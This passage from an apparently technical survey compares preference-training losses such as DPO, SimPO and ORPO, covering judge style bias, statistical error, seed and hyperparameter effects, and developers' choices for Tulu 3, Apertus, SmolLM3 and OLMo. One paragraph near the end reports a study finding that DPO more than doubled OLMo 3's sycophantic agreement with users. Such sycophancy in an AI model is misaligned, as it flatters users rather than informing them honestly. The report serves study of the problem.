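The survey's text says that ORPO consistently has the highest average on both Base models, but its table shows this only for Mistral. On Llama-3-Base, ORPO scores 34.5, behind KTO, SimPO and the leader, SLiC-HF (a version of SLiC with an SFT term), which scores 35.1. ORPO's lead on Mistral-Base comes mostly from IFEval, where it raised the starting model's score from 3.4% to 28.4%, while none of the other four losses got above 12.9%. Without IFEval, ORPO's lead over KTO falls from 3.0 points to 0.4. An SFT term probably helps a model that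 has barely learned to follow precise instructions. Llama-3-Base started at 29.0% on IFEval and had less room to improve.

On the two Instruct models, whether preference training appears to help at all depends on the evaluation suite. SimPO nearly doubled Mistral-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but all nine losses in the survey lowered that model's leaderboard average. Seven of the nine lowered Llama-3-Instruct's. A developer who looked only at the leaderboard would conclude that preference training on these data isn't worth doing, whichever loss is used. Most of the drops are about a point or less, so it is safer to read them as no benefit than as harm.

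Rankings also differ between individual tests in the suite. On Llama-3-Base, SimPO has the best IFEval score of the five losses and the worst mathematics score. It ranks last in mathematics in three of the four settings, sometimes by only a tenth of a point. SimPO also came last of the main four when Gorbatovski and colleagues trained on mathematics, so this weakness has appeared with two kinds of preference data.

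### Judges that reward style

The low correlations between the two suites fit a wider pattern in which benchmarks of the same kind correlate more strongly with each other than with benchmarks of another kind. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared how several benchmarks score eight leading language models. Arena-Hard, which uses a judge model, correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote. LiveBench and HELM, two collections of questions with known answers, correlated at 0.94. Correlations between the judge or voting benchmarks and the known-answer benchmarks were only 0.40 to 0.68.

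To find out why, Feuer and colleagues had four judge models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, rate each Arena-Hard answer overall and for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They then calculated how closely the rating for each criterion followed the overall rating across the evaluated models.

| Rating | Correlation with the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
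| Completeness | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.88 |
| Safety | 0.73 |
| Conciseness | 0.11 |

These numbers don't prove that style determines the verdict. The same judge produces both ratings, so a general liking for an answer could raise all its scores, including style. Better models may also be better in several ways at once.

Their second experiment gives stronger evidence because it systematically changes the answers of their best-scoring model. They ran the benchmark again on the changed answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the researchers themselves changed one important fact in each answer. In the others, a language model rewrote the answers with instructions to leave the facts alone.

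| Change to every answer | Fall in Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The penalty for making an answer shorter was almost five times the penalty for making it wrong. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because compression and sarcasm alter every sentence, while one false statement leaves most of a long answer intact. A compressed answer may also be harder to read. Even so, a 63% penalty for answers that should contain the same facts is large enough to determine the ranking of training methods whose scores differ by a few points.

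An evaluation suite's questions seem to affect rankings less than its judge does. When Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's technical questions with questions from non-technical internet forums, such as one on history, the ranking of models barely changed. Changing the judge's instructions or the opponent model had more effect. Two suites with quite different questions can produce similar rankings because their judges favor the same kinds of answers. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both rank SimPO first, but those results are less independent than they appear.

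Preference training on UltraFeedback shifts models toward responses that these judges rate highly. Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing tests with known answers into a suite called SOS-Bench. They used it to test versions of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on three SFT datasets, before and after DPO.

| SFT data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mixture | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
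| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

Arena-Hard scores rise by 4.6 to 22.8 points. World knowledge falls by one to two points in every case, and the changes in instruction-following are within the margin of error. Safety improves clearly only with the Magpie data. DPO more than doubled the judge's score for the Magpie model, but so large a gain in quality is hard to reconcile with the other three columns.

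Feuer and colleagues also tried other preference losses in this set-up. Some, most notably ORPO, did better than DPO, but none improved on the SFT model in every category. ORPO looks better on tests with known answers than on AlpacaEval 2, as it did on Mistral-Base in the survey. Feuer and colleagues did not measure which losses produce the style that judges favour, so the link between judges' style preferences and the ranking of the variants remains an inference.

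### What length control changes

Benchmark designers commonly correct for only one aspect of style, length. Meng and colleagues report both the raw and the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. For Mistral-Instruct, both win rates are based on the same models, answers and judge's verdicts, so comparing them shows how much the correction alone can reorder the losses.

| Loss | Length-controlled | Rank | Raw | Rank |
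|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 32.1% | 1 | 34.8% | 1 |
| R-DPO | 27.3% | 2 | 24.5% | 7 |
| DPO | 26.8% | 3 | 24.9% | 3.5 |
| RRHF | 25.3% | 4 | 24.8% | 5 |
| KTO | 24.5% | 5.5 | 23.6% | 8 |
| ORPO | 24.5% | 5.5 | 24.9% | 3.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 24.1% | 7 | 24.6% | 6 |
| CPO | 23.8% | 8 | 28.8% | 2 |
| IPO | 20.3% | 9 | 20.3% | 9 |

CPO drops from second to eighth under length control, while R-DPO, which has a length penalty, rises from seventh to second. The rank correlation between raw and length-controlled win rates is only about 0.4. CPO training makes this model's answers unusually long, so CPO's rank depends almost entirely on whether the benchmark corrects for length. CPO beats DPO by nearly four points on raw win rate but trails it by three under length control, so a paper that reported only one of these measures could present CPO as either better or worse than DPO.

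Length control affects the five main losses much less. On Mistral-Instruct, SimPO stays first and IPO last, and the correlation between the two orders is 0.9. The correlation is also 0.9 on Mistral-Base, where IPO and KTO swap the last two places. Length control therefore can't explain why these five rank so differently on AlpacaEval 2 and on the Open LLM Leaderboard. It doesn't adjust for a judge's other biases, including the bias against an unusual tone that Feuer and colleagues measured, and it doesn't check whether the answer is correct.

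## How much of a ranking is tuning or chance

The scores behind all these rankings vary slightly with the test prompts, the random seed and the hyperparameter search. When two losses score half a point apart, a change in any of these can reverse their order, and the reversal can then be mistaken for an effect of the new dataset. A different order on a second dataset is evidence about the data only if the gaps are larger than this noise.

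### Error from the choice of prompts

A win rate on a few hundred prompts is an estimate of what the model would score on all prompts of that kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an imaginary, unlimited pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool. For a model that wins a share $p$ of $n$ comparisons, it is

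$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a win rate of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 points for 200 prompts and 1.8 points for AlpacaEval's 805. The true win rate lies within about two standard errors of the measured one 95% of the time, so a score of 50% on 200 prompts is compatible with a true win rate of 43% to 57%.

Spangher and colleagues found IPO 18 points behind DPO on HH-RLHF, using 200 prompts. The squared standard errors of two independent scores add up, so the gap between them has a standard error of 4.8 points. The gap is 3.7 standard errors wide, which an unlucky draw of prompts can't plausibly explain.

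Showing that the dataset changed the ranking is harder, because it means comparing the gap between the two losses on HH-RLHF with the gap on TL;DR, where they tied. The comparison includes error from four scores, which raises the standard error to 6.7 points, so the change in the gap is only 2.7 standard errors. This is still good evidence, but a five-point change between these two datasets would have been indistinguishable from chance.

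### Two models on the same prompts

These calculations treat the two scores as independent, which they rarely are. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard prompts, both models score lower, and the bad luck cancels in the difference. Miller therefore recommends a paired test, which works with the difference between the two models on each prompt. Its standard error is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

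where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts.

When answers are either right or wrong, the gap between two models' scores depends only on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters is 26 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems. If the two models' errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 340 problems, with SimPO right on 183 and DPO on 157. The standard error of the lead is roughly the square root of the number of disagreements, here 18 problems, so the lead is 1.4 standard errors, as before. If the models disagreed on only 150 problems, with SimPO right on 88 and DPO on 62, the same lead would be 2.1 standard errors.

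Models trained from the same checkpoint probably agree on individual problems more often than unrelated models do, so a paired test could well strengthen the evidence for SimPO under that scoring rule. Readers can't run that test from a table of overall scores. Miller asks researchers to publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations.

He also gives a formula for the smallest difference that a benchmark can reliably detect. The next table applies it to four test sizes. It uses his example assumptions that success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across prompts and that the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5. Each figure is the true gap, in points, that a paired test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

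| Prompts | One answer per prompt | Ten answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13.2 | 7.5 |
| 500 (Arena-Hard) | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| 805 (AlpacaEval 2) | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| 1,319 (GSM8K) | 5.1 | 2.9 |

Sampling ten answers per question reduces the error that comes from which answer the model happens to write. Making the model deterministic does not have the same benefit, because a question it would answer correctly 60% of the time then counts as fully right, and one at 40% as fully wrong. In Miller's example, this adds exactly as much variation between questions as it removes within them.

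### Two runs of the same method

A paired test can show that one trained model is better than another, but this doesn't establish that its loss is better. Training again with a different random seed changes the order of the preference pairs, among other things, and produces a different model. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, added an exploration bonus to a version of DPO that collects new pairs during training. They warn that changing the seed can shift win rates by up to 3 to 4 points on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Their method led its DPO baseline by 2.0 and 2.3 points on those benchmarks, so its lead could be due to the seed.

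In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO on HelpSteer3 using eight seeds. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 54.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs. The gap between two runs that differ only in seed would therefore have a standard deviation of 3.4 points. The spread was only about one point on IFEval, where a program checks the answers.

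SimPO's leads of 3.8 to 6.4 points in its own paper are one to two times that size. The four leads are more convincing together, because SimPO is ahead in every comparison and its average lead of 5.0 points is about three standard errors from zero. This assumes that Meng and colleagues' runs varied as much as Kruzhilov's, which used a different model and judge.

Kruzhilov also measured how far apart two equivalent methods can score. He subtracted a constant from the DPO loss and divided the result by β, which doesn't change which model minimizes the loss, then multiplied the learning rate by β to compensate. With plain gradient descent, the two versions should take the same steps apart from rounding errors. Over eight seeds each, their average length-controlled win rates still differed by 0.8 points and their strict IFEval scores by 1.1, though neither difference was significant. A one-point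 gap between two DPO variants may therefore be due to chance, even when each is averaged over eight runs.

Some set-ups are far less stable. *Random Is Hard to Beat* compares ways of choosing pairs for online DPO, with three seeds per setting. Qwen3-1.7B, trained for harmlessness on random pairs with GPT-5-mini as judge, had an average win rate of 85.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Llama-3.2-3B, trained the same way but with a weak reward model as judge, averaged 73.7%, with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Two runs at 96% and one at 29% would produce those figures. Selecting pairs by the model's uncertainty instead raised the average to 96.5% and cut the standard deviation to 0.3 points. With only one seed, random selection might have looked about as good as uncertainty-based selection or far worse.

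### Three ways to tune a comparison

Hyperparameters add another source of error, and more seeds do not remove it. The comparisons in earlier sections handle tuning in three main ways.

| Design | Example | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of settings for every loss | Spangher and colleagues tried 27 combinations per method | Favors losses whose good settings happen to fall on the grid |
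| One shared setting | Li used β = 0.1 for DPO, KTO and SimPO, and the same value for IPO | Favors losses that suit the shared value |
| A tuned new loss against copied baselines | Jang took the KTO and ORPO scores from the SimPO paper | Favors the new loss and preserves the old order |

An equal grid is the fairest of the three, but it still inflates the winning scores. If all 27 settings of a loss were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, a single run would have about a 2% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations above the mean. With 27 runs, the chance that at least one scores that high is nearly half, and the best run is on average two standard deviations above the mean. The last column below converts this into points, using Kruzhilov's standard deviation of 2.4.

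| Runs tried | Expected lead of the best run over the mean, in standard deviations | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 6.0 |

If every loss gets 27 runs, picking the best run inflates each loss's score by the same amount on average, so the effect mostly cancels. The best scores of two identical losses would still typically differ by one or two points. If a new loss is no better than DPO but gets 27 runs to DPO's one, it will appear 4.8 points better. That gap is about as large as SimPO's average lead in its own paper, but Meng and colleagues tuned the baselines too, so picking the best run is unlikely to explain SimPO's whole lead.

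Correcting for a lucky winning score takes little compute compared with the search for settings. A researcher can choose the settings on one set of prompts, retrain with new seeds and report only the new runs, scored on other prompts. On average, the new scores are not inflated by the luck that helped those settings win, but they still reflect any real advantage the settings have.

### Why β does not carry over

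Sharing one setting across losses is a problem partly because β doesn't have the same effect in each. Training moves the model in proportion to the slope of the loss, which for DPO is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, or $\beta/2$ at the start. Halving β therefore also halves the first step, as Kruzhilov points out. In IPO, where the corresponding setting is τ, the slope at the start is $1/\tau$, so halving τ doubles the first step.

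The next table shows the initial slope of each loss per nat of log-probability. The SimPO row assumes $\gamma = 0.5$ and two 200-token answers that are equally likely under the starting model.

| Loss | Setting | Slope at the start | Slope with the setting halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| KTO | β = 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| SimPO | β = 2 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| IPO | τ = 0.1 | 10 | 20 |

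With plain gradient descent and one learning rate, IPO's first step would be 200 times as large as DPO's. Most developers use AdamW, an optimizer that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels constant factors. Kruzhilov calculates that this cancellation works well for DPO when β is between 0.01 and 0.2, the usual range. The difference in first-step size is therefore probably a minor problem in most published comparisons.

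β affects when training slows down, even with AdamW. The slope of the DPO loss falls to half its initial value at a margin of 11 nats when β is 0.1, and at 110 nats when β is 0.01. The margin the model reaches depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, so the best β depends on them too.

Kruzhilov measured this with plain gradient descent on HelpSteer3, keeping the learning rate fixed. The usual view is that a smaller β lets the model move farther from its reference. As β fell from 0.3 to 0.0025, the distance did rise, from 0.01 to 1.00 nats per token. But at a β of 0.0005 it dropped back to 0.04. He explains this by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once the slope falls below some tolerance $\varepsilon$. Setting the slope equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for the margin gives

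$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{\beta}{\varepsilon} - 1\right)$$

If β is below $2\varepsilon$, the slope is too small from the start and the model hardly moves. The margin is largest when β is about $4.6\varepsilon$, and a higher β reduces it again. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ stands for the learning-rate schedule, the noise in the gradients and the length of training. Changing the dataset can change the gradient noise and the length of training, and therefore the β at which the model moves farthest.

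Label noise is another reason to retune β. Suppose annotators choose the better answer with probability $\sigma((r_w - r_l)/s)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the better and worse answers and a larger $s$ means noisier choices. If the penalty for moving away from the reference model has weight $w$, repeating the derivation of DPO gives $\beta = w/s$. Keeping the same penalty weight on a dataset with twice the noise therefore requires halving β. The labels alone don't determine $s$, because doubling both $s$ and all the rewards leaves every choice probability unchanged.

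Validation loss doesn't help choose β either. The DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the margin, so a margin of 100 at β = 0.01 gives the same loss as a margin of 50 at β = 0.02. Kruzhilov trained models on UltraFeedback with these two values of β, doubling the learning rate for the smaller β. Their final validation losses were 0.521 and 0.522, but their length-controlled win rates, averaged over four seeds, were 48.6% and 62.4%.

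That gap of nearly 14 points is between two models trained with the same loss on the same pairs, and it is more than twice SimPO's largest lead over DPO in the SimPO paper. Kruzhilov used plain gradient descent, small LoRA adapters and a 14-billion-parameter open model as judge, so the gap could be smaller in a more typical setup. Still, a researcher who picked DPO's settings by validation loss could easily have put DPO first or last in a table of variants.

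### Testing many pairs of losses

Five losses form ten pairs, so if all five are equally good and a researcher tests every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false discovery could be as high as 40%. Someone who spots a reversal in a finished table has in effect made all ten comparisons, even if they report only one.

Li used the Bonferroni correction in his test of 20 losses. Holm's correction gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real differences. With ten comparisons, it compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by ten, the next with 5% divided by nine, and so on until one fails. If the three smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.0052 and 0.03, the first two are significant under Holm's correction, but only the first is under Bonferroni's.

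IPO's change of position between TL;DR and HH-RLHF has a p-value of about 0.007 before correction for multiple comparisons. It was the largest change among the six direct variants that Spangher and colleagues compared with DPO, so a fair correction multiplies the p-value by six, to about 0.04. That is only just significant at the 0.05 level, and the calculation leaves out variation between training runs. Researchers can avoid most of this correction by choosing one comparison in advance, such as SimPO against DPO.

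### An unstable order, or no order at all

A low rank correlation between two datasets can come from a real reversal or from near-ties between the losses. If the order really changes, a developer should test the losses on their own data. If the losses are nearly tied, the developer can pick whichever takes the least compute.

Repeating the experiment on the same dataset, with new seeds and a new search for settings, would separate the two.

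| | Order when repeated on the same dataset | Order on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Stable order | similar | similar |
| Unstable order | similar | different |
| No order | different | different |

The expected correlation between two repeats of the same comparison depends on how much the losses' true scores differ. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and single runs vary around them with a standard deviation of 2.4, the expected correlation is $1^2/(1^2 + 2.4^2)$, or 0.15. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, it is 0.81. A correlation of 0.2 between datasets would therefore be normal in the first case, but in the second it would be a sign that the ranking had really changed.

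The KTO and SimPO papers came close to such a repeat. Both trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, but their rankings had a correlation of −0.5. The eight losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback with Llama 3.2 3B scored within 1.1 points of one another, which also suggests no real order. IPO's large drop on HH-RLHF looks more like a real change, although differences in how the methods were trained, rather than the data, could have caused it.

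Researchers can claim "no practical difference" between two losses only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within a range that developers would ignore, such as one point either way. A non-significant result is not enough. Kruzhilov's two equivalent versions of DPO differed by 0.8 points after eight runs each, with a 95% interval of roughly −1.3 to 2.9, which extends beyond one point in both directions.

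### What an adequate test would look like

An adequate experiment would train models with every loss on every dataset, from the same starting model and with the same number of pairs. It could use DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF, HelpSteer3 and the Tulu 3 mixture. Each of the 20 combinations would get its own search over 20 settings, with ranges suited to the loss, followed by five new runs at the chosen setting. That makes 500 runs, about a seventh as many as Spangher and colleagues carried out. All the models would then answer the same held-out prompts, from one suite scored by a judge and one with known answers.

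The analysis would split the scores as in the comparison of DPO with PPO, with an extra term for variation between seeds. For loss $j$ on dataset $i$ with seed $k$, the score is

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + d_i + a_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $d_i$ the effect of the dataset, $a_j$ the effect of the loss, $c_{ij}$ their interaction and $e_{ijk}$ the variation between seeds. Repeated runs make it possible to tell the interaction from chance. If the $c_{ij}$ are near zero and the $a_j$ are not, the order is stable. If both are near zero, there is no order. A large interaction can also come from a lead that grows from 2 points to 8, so the researcher still has to check whether any lead changes sign.

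Answers from five runs to the same prompt are not independent, so they don't count as five separate prompts. Miller recommends treating such related answers as a cluster when computing standard errors. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, clustering made the standard error three times as large.

With a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs, five seeds per combination of method and dataset would be enough to reliably detect a 6-point change in a method's lead from one dataset to another. Detecting a 2-point change would take about 45 seeds per combination.

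A variant that is no better than DPO in general still has a 1 in 16 chance of beating it on all four datasets. With six datasets, the chance of winning on all of them falls to 1 in 64. Adding datasets would therefore do more to support a claim about preference data in general than adding prompts would.

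## What developers of open models chose on their own data

Developers with a model to release run a few trials to pick a loss, rather than 500. Their choices are still a useful check on the research papers, because they test on a strong starting model and a broad set of benchmarks, and most have no new loss of their own to promote. But they tend to tune the method they already favor and stop once it works, and cost and available code also affect what they choose.

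### Tulu 3 drops SimPO

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, compared four methods for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which built the Tulu 3 models on Llama 3.1. Three of them were DPO, SimPO and PPO. The fourth, length-normalized DPO, divides each log-ratio by the answer's number of tokens:

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\ell(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\ell(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

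This method is SimPO with the reference model added back and the constant $\gamma$ removed. Every run started from an early SFT checkpoint and used UltraFeedback, so the comparison tests whether the published ranking holds with a new starting model and evaluation suite, but doesn't test it on new preference data.

| Method | Settings tried | Average score, worst setting | Average score, best setting |
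|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | | | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| DPO | 1 | | 55.2 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |

Only length-normalized DPO improved on the SFT checkpoint, so Lambert and colleagues tuned it further and adopted it. SimPO came last, although it had won on the same dataset in its own paper. One of its two settings was within the range that Meng and colleagues recommend. SimPO had about a twelfth as many updates as DPO, but too little training would have left it near the SFT checkpoint's 55.7, and it lost three or four points.

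The lead of length-normalized DPO over plain DPO is much less certain. Plain DPO had only one run, which made three passes over the data and scored 55.2. Four runs of length-normalized DPO with the same learning rate and number of passes scored 46.8, 53.4, 55.2 and 55.7. Length-normalized DPO got its best score with one pass, 3.9 points higher than with three passes at the same β. Plain DPO had no run with one pass, and it might have gained as much.

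Lambert and colleagues later compared PPO with DPO on a version of their own preference mixture, using the same prompts for both. PPO's average score was slightly lower, whereas Ivison and colleagues had found that PPO did better on all five of their datasets. The new comparison was less favorable to PPO because the team trained its reward model only once and did not tune it. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about four hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. The team kept DPO mainly because it needed less compute.

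They did not report repeating the comparison with SimPO on the new mixture. They used length-normalized DPO to decide which prompts and pairs to include, so the mixture may suit that loss better than others. With this loss, models trained on the mixture scored higher than models trained on UltraFeedback, by 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.3 at 70 billion.

Even a comparison of two datasets can depend on the settings. The team trained the 70B model on two mixtures at two learning rates.

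| Learning rate | Earlier mixture | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.2 | 74.4 |

The earlier mixture scores 1.6 points higher than the final one at the higher rate but 3.2 points lower at the lower rate, so a developer who tested both only at the higher rate would have kept the worse mixture.

### Apertus 1.5 tests length normalization again

The fullest comparison from 2026 comes from the developers of the Apertus models: ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing center. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) tested standard, length-normalized and online DPO on pairs they had built themselves. They took only the prompts from OLMo 3's preference data and had 24 models, from 0.5 to 675 billion parameters, answer each one. A large Qwen model rated the answers from 1 to 5, and they used the highest-rated answer as the chosen one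 and the lowest-rated as the rejected one.

For standard DPO, they ran 60 combinations of β, learning rate and batch size, starting from the SFT version of the earlier Apertus 8B. For length-normalized DPO, they first ran 16 combinations of β and learning rate. The table compares the best run of each method.

| Measure | After SFT | Standard DPO | Length-normalized DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 benchmarks | 47.8 | 51.9 | 53.3 |
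| IFEval | 60.1 | 58.0 | 64.1 |
| DROP (reading) | 42.7 | 45.1 | 47.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 54.1 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| AlpacaEval, Llama 3.3 as judge | 5.1 | 37.7 | 30.2 |

Length-normalized DPO leads by 1.4 points on average, even though standard DPO had more runs and so more chances to score well by luck. This is better evidence for length normalization than Tulu 3's comparison, where the winner had the extra runs. It also comes from different preference data, so the advantage is not limited to UltraFeedback. However, each setting was run only once, and standard DPO leads by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval.

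The best β for length-normalized DPO was 25, five times Tulu 3's final value. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 25 was the only one of the first four β values tested that improved on the SFT model. Using Tulu 3's β at that learning rate would have made length-normalized DPO appear to harm the model.

Xu and colleagues then tried online DPO, in which the current model writes new answers for each batch and a judge picks the best and worst. On an intermediate Apertus 1.5 checkpoint, they compared it with length-normalized DPO on fixed pairs and with two combinations of the methods. They evaluated each on the benchmarks that guided development and on a held-out set.

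| Training | Development benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Fixed pairs | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online pairs | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Fixed pairs, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 |
| Both mixed in each step | 55.5 | 53.8 |

Replacing fixed pairs with online ones added 1.2 points on the held-out benchmarks, about as much as length normalization added to the average in the earlier test. The mixture scored highest, but online DPO alone matched it on the final 8B checkpoints, so the team chose online DPO because it was simpler. The same settings failed on a 70B model, whose answers shrank from an average of 280 tokens to 160. The team therefore trained the released 70B model on fixed pairs with the length-normalized loss before moving to online pairs.

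These sweeps covered only forms of DPO, so they don't show how IPO, KTO, ORPO or SimPO would have done on the same pairs. IPO would have been interesting to include because the pairs have very predictable labels. The average gap between the two answers is 3.8 points out of a possible 4, and a single weak model wrote 38% of the rejected answers.

### SmolLM3 chooses a different loss

*SmolLM3* (2025) reports that Hugging Face used the anchored loss APO to train a 3-billion-parameter model because APO was more stable than DPO and scored higher in internal tests.

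Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the test behind the choice. The team tried several losses available in its training library, TRL. For direct answers, it used a part of the Tulu 3 data that targets precise instructions. For reasoning, it took the same prompts and paired a chosen answer from Qwen3-32B with a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. APO-Zero, the version of APO that raises the chosen answer's probability, did best overall on tests the data did not target. It also scored 15 to 20 points higher on IFEval than the SFT checkpoint, though that figure does not compare it with DPO.

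Gorbatovski and colleagues found that APO-Zero performed worse than DPO on UltraFeedback with an 8B model. But the loss functions they tested performed almost equally well on a 3B model, the size of SmolLM3, so their results may not conflict with SmolLM3's.

The data may also have given APO-Zero an advantage. To build the instruction-following pairs, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o relax one constraint in a prompt, then used an answer to the relaxed prompt as the rejected answer. For example, a request for three paragraphs without commas might become a request for three paragraphs. DPO is prone to likelihood displacement when the two answers differ mainly in one constraint, and APO-Zero is designed to prevent this. Hugging Face does not offer this explanation, and it would not apply to the Qwen pairs, whose answers differ greatly in quality.

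After choosing the loss, Hugging Face tuned the learning rate and β for SmolLM3. The best learning rate was about ten times smaller than the one for SFT, and the best β was 0.1. Lower values of β left the model worse than before preference training. The playbook says that a low β keeps the model close to its reference, but a low β normally lets the model move further away. SmolLM3 more likely got worse because it moved too far.

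Scores stayed stable between 2,000 and 340,000 preference pairs, though they declined somewhat in reasoning mode above 100,000. Lambert and colleagues, by contrast, had found that adding more unique prompts kept improving Tulu 3. Advice on how much data to collect may therefore transfer no better than advice on which loss to use.

### OLMo keeps DPO and changes the pairs

Ai2 also develops OLMo, a family of models with public training data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes DPO with on-policy preference pairs at every model size. For OLMo 3, the developers kept DPO but changed how they built the pairs.

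*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that more SFT on reasoning by Qwen3-32B made the OLMo 3 reasoning model worse. The model had apparently learned what it could by imitation. The developers then used the same Qwen answers as chosen answers and paired them with much worse ones, and DPO on these pairs improved the model. The idea, called delta learning, is that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when neither is better than what it already writes.

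In *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) report that a model's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 76.0% to 46.4% after fine-tuning on weak answers, but rose to 81.5% after DPO on weak data. Pan and colleagues had instead found that the quality of the chosen answers mattered most and that the gap between chosen and rejected answers added little. Their starting model was weak enough to learn a lot from copying good answers, which OLMo 3's reasoning model could not do. ORPO's SFT term should therefore hurt a strong model on delta-learning pairs, although neither source tests this.

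*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the preference data for the conversational version of OLMo 3 contain 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs selected with GPT-4.1 as judge and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. In the same paper, the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after the DPO stage. Training only on the delta-learning pairs produced more of this agreement than training only on the GPT-judged ones. A ranking by average benchmark score would not show this difference, which comes from the pairs and not the loss.

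### Preference training beside verifiable rewards

Many developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards only correct ones. It suits mathematics, code and precise instructions. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert compares the excitement over DPO methods in 2024 with that over reinforcement learning in 2025. Interest in reinforcement learning may be one reason recent releases say less about DPO variants.

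Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 still use preference training, running DPO between SFT and RLVR. The scores of the largest Tulu 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, show what each stage adds.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, including safety | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

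DPO accounts for nearly all the improvement in chat but makes the model worse at competition mathematics. RLVR then raises the mathematics score above its level before DPO. RLVR adds only 0.4 points to the average at 8 billion parameters and 0.1 points at 70 billion.

Apertus 1.5 reverses the last two stages, running DPO after RLVR. DPO raised the average on the development benchmarks from 49.3 to 54.8 for the 8B model and from 55.3 to 61.2 for the 70B model. Mathematics scores rose by more than four points at both sizes. Longer RLVR might have produced some of the 8B gain without DPO, because scores were still rising when RLVR ended.

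Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 without reinforcement learning, mostly for lack of time. It later added reinforcement learning for direct answers to mathematics problems, which nearly doubled the model's score with APO on AIME 2025, a competition exam. Part of reinforcement learning's usual advantage over DPO comes from training on answers the model generates during training, which DPO can also use. The playbook cites an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B by researchers at FAIR, Meta's research lab. DPO on a fixed set of answers raised the model's score on 500 competition problems from 47.4% to 53.7%. Online DPO, which uses newly generated answers, reached 58.7%, and GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, reached 58.1%.

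OLMo 3 also has a version with no preference stage, which *Represented but misread* (2026) describes as reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model. The Think and Instruct versions, meant for reasoning and conversation, both include DPO.

### What UltraFeedback would have predicted

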